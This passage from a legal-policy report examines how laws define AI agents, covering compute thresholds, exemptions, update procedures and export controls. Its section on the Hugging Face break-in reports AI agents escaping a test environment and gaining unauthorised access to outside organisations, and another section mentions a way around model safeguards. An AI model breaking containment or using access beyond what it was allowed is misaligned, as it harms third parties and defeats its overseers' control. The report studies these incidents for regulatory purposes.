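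Another possible proxy is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies commit to limits based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. But it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly as agents. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and supported shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

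### What a compute threshold can do for agents

None of these numbers shows whether a system is an agent. A company could turn a chatbot into an agent that runs unattended all night by writing a scaffold and connecting it to another supplier's model, without doing any training. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold this company would not reach.

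A law on agents could still use a compute threshold, but only to decide which developers must have their models tested with a good scaffold and a realistic budget. A regulator could also demand the same tests for a model under the threshold that performed unusually well. Duties concerning agents, such as keeping logs and providing a way to stop them, would depend on what the finished product can do as supplied. A small firm could usually work that out from the product's tools and settings, without counting operations or timing anybody's work.

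## Exemptions and clauses for updating a definition

A broad capability test covers some things that nobody wants to regulate, so drafters usually add exceptions and give somebody the power to revise the definition. These clauses can affect a law's reach more than the definition does. For example, the European Commission's first big case about AI agents depends on an exemption for testing, because nobody disputes that the agents were AI.

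### The cluster munitions treaty

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some submunitions do not explode at first, and later kill people who find them. Armies dropped hundreds of millions of them on South-East Asia in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a history of the treaty. Five years of effort in the CCW did not even produce a mandate to negotiate a ban, so a group of governments led by Norway wrote a treaty outside the CCW and adopted it in May 2008.

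Article 2 of the treaty starts with a broad definition, which covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It then excludes several kinds of munition, including those that release only smoke or flares and those designed exclusively for air defence. The exclusion that caused the most argument is for munitions that meet all five of these criteria:

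- The munition contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to explode.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down.

The same sentence of the treaty gives the reason for these criteria, which is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions" (quoted from the copy published as Rheinmetall's *Convention on cluster munitions*). The limit on numbers and the single-target requirement address area effects, since two submunitions that each target one vehicle do not hit a whole field. The electronic features address the risks from unexploded submunitions. The minimum weight helps with both, because fewer heavy submunitions fit into a shell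 and a large dud is easier to see.

A munition has to meet all five criteria to be exempt from the ban, so a manufacturer cannot make an old bomblet legal just by fitting a self-destruct fuse. The negotiators had good reason to distrust such fuses, because Israeli bomblets that had them left far more duds in Lebanon in 2006 than tests had suggested. Some governments had wanted to exempt any munition with a low enough failure rate, but that rate depends on the ground and on who runs the test, whereas an inspector can simply count and weigh submunitions.

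Campaigners objected that any exclusion would protect weapons governments already owned, and they were largely right. The treaty let Germany and France keep their artillery shells that carried two sensor-guided submunitions each. The treaty's numerical limits are also somewhat arbitrary, since a munition with ten submunitions is not much more dangerous than one with nine. And a submunition can detect a "single target object" without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

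Still, the criteria have produced clear results. They exclude the German shell from the ban but not the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which works on a similar principle but scatters forty warheads of less than four kilograms each. Britain copied the exclusion word for word into its law, in the schedule *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) keeps the five criteria but drops the statement of purpose, so an official there only has to check the hardware. The parties have not amended the definition. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, so the criteria did not need the approval of the governments that are hardest to satisfy in the CCW.

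Copying these criteria into a treaty on autonomous weapons would not work. The German shell's submunitions search for a vehicle and attack it with no further human input. If the gunners know only that there are tanks somewhere in the area, the shell is probably a LAWS under Paragraph 25. The sensor that helps to exempt the shell from one treaty would therefore bring it under the other. An exclusion has to address the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

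### Exclusions left for later

In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, subparagraph C of Paragraph 25 made the definition "without prejudice to" any future understanding, to later changes, and to "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The adopted text keeps at least the first of these reservations, and Turkey relied on that one. The subparagraph gives no criteria for excluding a weapon.

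Leaving exclusions open probably helped the group agree. A government that wanted to protect its missile defences could accept the definition and ask for an exclusion later. But the draft did not specify which systems might qualify, what harm an exclusion should avoid, or who would have to prove that a weapon was harmless. Governments will have to argue about these questions while the GGE writes its instrument, and by then they will know which weapons each exclusion would save from a ban.

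The group could model such an exclusion on the cluster munitions treaty. It could exempt a defensive gun only as long as the gun fires solely at incoming missiles, protects a fixed site or a vehicle, operates where there are no civilians, and has a crew able to stop it. That would be better than exempting all "air defence systems", because the same gun can also shoot at people on the ground.

The alternative, which Norway preferred, is to keep the gun inside the definition but attach few duties to it. General duties, such as training the crew, would then still apply, whereas an exclusion removes a weapon from every rule in the treaty, including rules that nobody objected to.

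### The AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* lists this among the main limits on the Act's scope. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An autonomous drone used only for military purposes is therefore outside the Act, but it is still subject to humanitarian law and to any rules the CCW eventually produces.

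The word "exclusively" prevents a company from exempting a general product by selling it to an army. A coding agent that both programmers and soldiers use stays under the Act as a product, although the army's military use of it is exempt. Because the exemption depends on purpose, it has the same weakness as other purpose tests. A government can claim that a use serves national security and refuse to explain it on the same grounds.

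The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. According to Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the second exemption includes research aimed at making a product.

There are good reasons for both exemptions. A university that trains a small model to study how it learns should not need the same paperwork as a company selling one. A developer also can't show that a model is safe enough to release without testing it first. But the testing exemption assumes that a system can do little harm until somebody sells it or starts using it. That is true of household appliances and was roughly true of spam filters, but it may not be true of autonomous agents.

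### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased research model had the "broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the AI Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. He said that the law's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service (Euronews, via Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

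A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official considered the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in this case. Hugging Face operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but the Act's wording does not support it very well. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act does exclude "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. That definition hardly covers an accident in a test that was supposed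 to be isolated.

The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of model developers. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run under the Commission's 2025 guidelines (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). A company that sells a model in Europe could therefore have breached its duties by testing that model carelessly, even before the sale. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that the Commission may see the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

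The lifecycle argument is weaker for a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. But in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum written before the break-in, Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a company that builds a model into a system puts it into service once its own staff start using that system, and that the Act then treats the model as being on the market. A company that uses an agent to develop its next product also can't claim the exemption for purely scientific research.

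Even on Pistillo's reading, testing before staff start using the system is probably exempt. The answer for OpenAI may therefore depend on whether its researchers were already using the model for other work, and perhaps on whether any of them were doing so in Europe. These are odd criteria, since neither made any difference to Hugging Face.

The Commission has not yet opened a formal case. Its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient. On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could start that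 month or in January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

### Conditions for exempting tests

A testing exemption could depend on containment, much as the cluster munitions exclusion depends on its five criteria. A developer would be exempt only while the agent had no route to outside systems, the developer logged its actions, and somebody could stop it. The exemption would end if the agent reached another company's computers, regardless of the developer's intent.

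EU chemicals law already does something similar. Pistillo notes that it regulates scientific research more lightly when the research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year "under controlled conditions", meaning with measures to limit exposure. He uses this to interpret the AI Act's exemption for science. It would be better to write the requirement for controlled conditions into the AI Act, so that courts don't have to borrow it from chemicals law.

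Strict conditions might discourage the tests that regulators most want, because a developer could avoid the risk of an accident by not testing an agent's hacking skills. A law would therefore have to require those tests and also exempt them. It could also set lighter conditions for small models, since a student's experiment does not need the containment that OpenAI's agents needed.

American state laws have a different gap. California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the definition covers the Hugging Face break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation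 designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all. The evaluation was designed to test hacking skills rather than deception, so the clause about evaluations may not have exempted it. But deception is hard to show without knowing what the agents were trying to do, and higher catastrophic risk is hard to show without a detailed investigation. A report is supposed to provide that information. Requiring several conditions at once makes sense when they limit an exemption, as in the cluster munitions treaty. Here they limit a duty to send in a short summary, which takes little enough effort that the duty could apply much more widely.

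### Who can change the wording

The main ways of updating these laws and treaties differ in who decides and how much they can change.

| Route | Who decides | What can change | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under the AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Compute threshold, benchmarks, Annex XIII | Apparently not |
| New EU legislation | Parliament and the Council | Anything in the Act | Yes, in July 2026 |
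| Annual review under SB 53 | A state department recommends, the legislature decides | Three definitions, including "frontier model" | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| Commission guidance | Commission | Its interpretation of the Act | Yes |
| Cluster munitions treaty amendment | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Anything in the treaty | No |
| CCW amendment | All parties, by consensus | Anything in the treaty | Yes, in 2001 |

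Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold for systemic risk "when necessary", for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power in an existing law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission does not appear to have used this power, and its *Article 51* page still gives the original threshold.

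The Commission can also change Annex XIII, its list of criteria for designating models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria start with the model's size, data and training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*), and also include its autonomy, its access to tools and how many businesses use it. By explaining how to measure autonomy and tool access, the Commission could come close to defining a dangerous agent without new legislation. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and put the systemic-risk criteria aside.

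Delegated acts can change only "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission could not use one to rewrite the definition of an AI system. In the 2021 draft, the definition depended on a list of techniques that the Commission could have updated. The final Act dropped the list, which made the definition more durable but left any change to Parliament and the Council.

In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It considers, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply. The department only makes recommendations, so an out-of-date threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it. Kaplan's evidence that some frontier models fall below the threshold came out less than a month before the first report was due.

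Guidance is the quickest way to keep a definition current. The Commission explained the definition of an AI system within days of the definition taking effect, and added its answer about agents without a vote in Parliament. But guidance can't make the law cover something the law's wording excludes, and a court may disagree with the guidance.

Treaty amendments are slow and usually bind only the governments that accept them. In 2001 the CCW's parties extended the treaty to cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Some parties have still not accepted the change, so the treaty's scope differs between members. This protects each government's consent, but it makes a treaty a bad place for a number that will need updating every year or two.

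### Speed, certainty and capture

Legislatures can act fairly quickly when they have a deadline. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval in July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Among other changes, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but at the rate METR reported in November, the length of task that agents can complete would more than quadruple in that time.

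The process was also hard on companies, which had been preparing for duties due to start in August 2026 and learned of the delay only weeks before. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that constant experimentation makes the Act less stable. Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* treats the Act's adaptability as an achievement, because the EU added rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating it. Both have a point, but a company can plan much more easily for a rule that changes on a known schedule than for one whose meaning changes after an accident. For example, if the Commission fines OpenAI on the theory that an escape ends the testing exemption, OpenAI can reasonably reply that the Act doesn't mention escapes.

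Giving a regulator more power also gives companies more reason to influence it. Companies have most of the data on compute and capability, and a change to a technical annex attracts less public attention than a bill. The EU tries to limit company influence through a scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models. Under the rules published on EUR-Lex, the panel's experts make public declarations of interests. Most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents in October. However, the Commission makes the decisions, and the experts' declarations don't protect it from political pressure.

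Legislatures are open to lobbying too, and an industry that likes an outdated definition only has to delay the vote to keep it. Arnold and Llerena therefore favour giving agencies narrow powers to refine what companies must report. A good version would let the regulator change thresholds and add systems quickly, as long as it published its reasons and gave some notice before the change applied to new training runs. Additions would lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed them. Permanent exemptions should need a legislative vote from the start, because companies have the most reason to lobby for them and the regulator may learn little about systems once they are exempt.

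## Defining AI agents for export controls

Export control depends on definitions even more than safety regulation does, because an exporter has to apply them before anything leaves the country. A company exporting software must work out whether its government has listed it, and may need a licence if so. Under American law, someone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to twenty years. Exporters therefore need definitions that an engineer can check a product against, and a phrase like "a high degree of autonomy" is too vague for that.

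### Lists, licences and end-use rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry describes an item, usually by technical parameters such as speed or range. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the entry and the destination.

End-use rules cover items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence even for an ordinary laptop if it knows that the buyer will use it for certain purposes, such as building missiles or supporting military intelligence in one of several countries. "Knowing" includes being aware that such a use is very likely. BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. *License to Model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls these "is informed" letters an informal tool and says that BIS is using them more.

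Many entries on export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on common lists by consensus and put them into their own law. Russia is a member, so it could veto an entry on AI agents, as it did the treaty on autonomous weapons. Even if the entry passed, it would not bind China, which is not a member.

The Wassenaar list once used autonomy as a test for drones, covering aircraft with "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", such as an autopilot. Autopilots later became common in hobbyists' drones, and Wassenaar's members replaced the phrase with conditions a manufacturer can measure, mainly how long the drone can fly out of its operator's sight.

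### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls aimed at companies that sold governments tools for breaking into phones and computers. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a running program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

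The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" means the information someone needs to make or use an item. The controls did not cover intrusion software itself, so a researcher could still cross a border with a virus on a laptop.

BIS published a draft rule to carry this out in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. An explanation of how to write the exploit is information for developing intrusion software, so a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send it to the German company whose program had the flaw. An American firm might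 have needed one to discuss the flaw with its own foreign engineers, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The draft also covered tools that companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

BIS never adopted that draft. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, who changed the text in December 2017. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it. They also exempt "cyber incident response", which means exchanging information about an attack with those dealing with it. The members narrowed "operation" to "command and control" and exempted software that only provides basic updates. BIS brought the revised controls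 into force in March 2022.

The 2013 definition described attackers' methods quite accurately, but defenders use the same methods and differ only in their purpose and in whom they tell about the flaws they find. The 2017 exemptions depend on those two differences. Defining a "hacking agent" by the steps it takes would create the same problem, since an agent that searches a company's code for flaws on the company's behalf does much the same as one looking for a way in.

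The Wassenaar entry probably covers some AI agents already. If a company specially designs an agent to deliver intrusion software and control it on infected machines, the agent fits the existing wording, regardless of its autonomy. Claude Code does not fit, even though a customer might use it that way, because Anthropic did not specially design it for that purpose.

### Software for satellite images

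BIS avoided this problem in January 2020 by writing an extremely narrow entry. It covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of AI model for images, to analyse satellite and aerial images automatically. The software must also do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples
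- even out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples
- train the network to detect the object from those examples
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

An engineer could determine within an hour whether an item meets these conditions. They would clearly exclude a phone's photo album and a neural network that a researcher trained to recognise tumours.

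But the entry covers only programs built on convolutional networks. Later in 2020, researchers showed that another kind of network, the transformer, could recognise images as well as convolutional networks. A program built on a transformer could do the same job and need no licence under this entry. A program that skipped the step of evening out rotation could also do the job without a licence under this entry.

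BIS had put the entry in a temporary category, 0Y521, where entries lapse after a year unless BIS renews them or gives the item a permanent place on the list. This limits how long an outdated definition can stay in force just because no one has revised it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use the same category for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it.

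### Chips built just under the limit

Chips are easier to define than software because a chip's maker has a figure for its performance. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on.

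Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection also reached 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip needed a licence. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections, which brought the A800 under control. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre, to stop companies from selling more, smaller chips instead. Nvidia responded with the H20. A chip of the H20's density needed a licence if it scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored 2,368.

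| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Processing score | Connection, gigabytes a second | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 had fast memory, which matters a lot when a chip runs a finished model rather than trains a new one. The score did not count memory, but in April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway.

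The threshold worked as a definition because Nvidia always knew which chips it covered, but that also let Nvidia design chips just under it. A threshold for agents would be even easier to avoid. If a licence depended on how many steps an agent could take without approval, a company could get under the limit by changing a setting, and its customer could change the setting back after the sale.

### Model weights above 10^26 operations

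In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the export control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model anywhere with suitable computers. The rule required a licence to export these weights to any country, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries.

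The entry did not cover published weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when the public can download a better one. That was sensible, but it meant that a developer in Texas could gain or lose a licence duty because a foreign competitor had released a model. The two companies might also disagree about which model was more powerful.

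Going by Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, the entry would also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. The control on model weights therefore stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after officials had promised not to enforce it.

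### The American rules in December 2026

The American list now has no entry for model weights or AI agents. The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its operator may need a licence too.

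Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists further changes, including licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The purpose, according to a BIS press release (2026), is to stop companies from renting chips in a third country to get around the restrictions on shipping them.

This is an end-use rule attached to a physical object. BIS could license the chips, so it did not have to decide whether renting out a computer counts as exporting it. It also did not need to define an AI agent, because the rule covers a Chinese company that rents enough computing power whether it trains a model or runs ten thousand agents, with an exception for recommender systems like those of online shops. The same method would not work for an American company that runs its model in the United States and lets foreigners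 use it over the internet, because no chip leaves the country.

The rule also shows that the choice of name can matter little. It uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term, but the change does not affect a chip's score.

### Two models named in a letter

The export control list has no entry for AI models, so the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter when it became concerned about two of them. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any country or giving any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could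 not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The letter defined the controlled items by their product names, so Anthropic knew what it covered, but other developers learned nothing from it about their own models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the American think tank R Street, objected that the government had published no criteria. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued more broadly in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*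 (2026).

The legal dispute was mainly about whether a person who gets an answer from a model has received an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. It compares the model's answers with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code.

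The government might reply, the essay says, that access may give away some of the technology, because a competitor can put a vast number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS does not have the power yet.

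The critics seem to have the better reading of the law. But the law addresses whether technology leaks out, while officials were reportedly worried about a different danger. A foreign intelligence service could break into a power company with only access to an agent, without having the weights or learning how the model works. If Congress wants to control that, it would do better to regulate access as a service than to ask courts to treat every answer as an export.

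### China's draft list

China has proposed an export control that names AI agents. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. From publication until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports any technology in the draft, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

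The draft would ban exports of the core technology of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This classifies an agent by whom it serves in China, regardless of its autonomy or its possible uses abroad. The ban is probably meant to keep foreigners from studying the systems that run Chinese ministries and power grids. A supplier can apply the test fairly easily because it knows who its customers are. The test is harder to apply if the supplier sells nearly the same agent to a ministry and a supermarket, since both versions share the same "core technology".

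The draft also covers "top-ranked" foundation models, according to the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). If "top-ranked" refers to a position among competing models, a developer's duties could change whenever somebody else releases a better one, as they could under the American rule of January 2025. This makes some sense for an exporting country, because it releases older technology from control. The ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue and states that most entries have specific technical indicators, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

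The Chinese draft is clearest about what counts as an export. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that it depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Under the draft, a company exports a restricted model if it installs the model on a customer's computers abroad, but not if it lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model). China proposed to leave out such remote access four months after the United States treated remote access to two models as an export.

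China can also stop agent technology from leaving the country by controlling who owns it. It blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a briefing on Chinese policy. It did this through its investment review, which needs no technical definition of an agent. The new registration duty also applies when a foreign buyer takes control of listed technology.

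### Weights, scaffold, product or access

When a programmer in Brazil uses Claude Code, the scaffold runs on the programmer's machine and the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls. The scaffold, which anyone can download, has crossed the border, and text crosses in both directions, but the weights, which are the expensive part, have not moved.

Weights are the best of the four candidates for a list entry. An exporter knows when it has sent them, because they are a file, and a recipient cannot easily make its own. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology even under the existing rules. But the same weights can drive an agent or a chatbot, so an entry for weights would control models and couldn't single out agents.

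Controlling scaffolds would achieve very little, because a foreign buyer can already download a basic one for free.

A control on finished agents would most directly cover the products that worry people. But an exporter would have to classify its product again each time it added a tool. A foreign buyer could also avoid the control by importing an unlisted model and adding a scaffold locally. The gun kits in *VanDerStok* raised the same problem, but their seller supplied most of the parts, whereas someone assembling an agent may get each part from a different country.

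Access matters most for harm, since it's how most people use the best models, but it fits export law worst. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that these laws suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", and not systems that produce unlimited outputs for people who may be anonymous. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. Agents make nationality harder to establish. If a Canadian firm's agent sends a request to an American model for a customer in a third country, the model's owner may see only the Canadian firm's account.

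### Three definitions and two ways of supplying AI

A government that wanted to control agents that can break into computers could write a functional definition, covering software specially designed to plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other programs, without approval for each step. A capability definition would instead cover any model that passes a set test of computer intrusion when a tester gives it ordinary tools. An end-use rule would cover any AI system whose supplier knows that the recipient will use it for military intelligence or unauthorised intrusion.

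| Definition | A company publishes a model's weights | A company sells access to an agent online |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Not covered, because the weights alone use no tools | Covered, along with most office assistants, if access is an export |
| Capability | Covered only if the law drops its exemption for published software | Covered if access is an export |
| End use | Rarely covered, because the publisher doesn't know who will download them | Covered once the supplier knows, if access is an export |

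The functional definition wrongly excludes the release that nobody can reverse and wrongly includes a tool for filling in spreadsheets. Just as BIS narrowed its definition for satellite images, a legislature could narrow this one by listing the steps of an intrusion. An engineer could then classify a product with confidence, but the definition would still exclude a general coding agent that can perform all of those steps, because its developer didn't specially design it for them.

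Only the capability definition could stop a dangerous model from being published. This would require testing the weights with a good scaffold before release and requiring permission to publish, which the American rules have avoided by exempting published software. The digital rights group EFF fought the export controls on encryption in the 1990s and helped to establish that software code is speech under the American constitution. It opposes controls on AI models on the same grounds. A court might treat weights differently because people can't read them the way they read source code, but a government that relied on this would take a considerable legal risk.

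The encryption dispute ended partly in a compromise that, from 2000, let developers publish encryption source code as long as they notified the government. China's draft treats AI similarly. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and a company that wants to make restricted AI technology open-source can get an automatic licence more or less as soon as it files. Notice gives officials some time to prepare, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

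An end-use rule suits online access to agents much better than chip sales. A chip maker loses control of a chip once it has sold it, whereas a company that runs an agent for its customers may notice that one of them is using it to attack a hospital, and can cut that customer off. The rule would need clear authority over remote access, and would have to deal with suppliers that prefer not to know what their customers are doing. The November rule on chips requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them, and a rule on access could do the same. This would mean more surveillance of ordinary users, most of whom are fixing code or writing reports.

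### Whether to list agents at all

There is a good case for leaving agents off the control lists. The scarce parts of an agent are the model weights and the chips that run them, and a government can control both without defining an agent. The software that turns a model into an agent is cheap and widely available. An entry broad enough to cover the agents people worry about would burden many exporters while hardly slowing a foreign government down. The existing entry on intrusion tools already covers software specially designed for intrusion.

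This view is weak because BIS can control an item without listing it. BIS had no list entry for Mythos and Fable, yet it used a letter that cut off every user in the world. With a published entry, even a clumsy one, Anthropic would have known beforehand what the government was worried about, and other developers would have had something to comply with. Those who oppose listing agents should therefore also want published limits on the letters, such as written criteria and an expiry date for each letter.

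A narrow, temporary entry for models that pass a defined test of computer intrusion would address that problem better than an entry for agents. It would cover weights that a company sends abroad and lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it. It would also exempt the reporting of flaws to those who can fix them, as the Wassenaar members did in 2017. The test would still be open to the disputes about scaffolds and budgets that make capability hard to measure, but a small firm that had only added a tool to somebody else's model would not have to run the test.

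The case against listing agents would be weaker if scaffolds became hard to copy. If one company's private scaffold made an ordinary model far better at breaking into computers, and competitors could not reproduce it for a year or two, a government would have reason to list that scaffold. It could do so by describing what the software does, and would still not need a general definition of an AI agent.

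## Competing definitions applied to the same systems

The definitions discussed so far are hard to compare because each had its own purpose and its own examples. To make the differences easier to see, this section applies four simple definitions to the same eight systems. The definitions and systems are the author's own illustrations and aren't taken from any statute.

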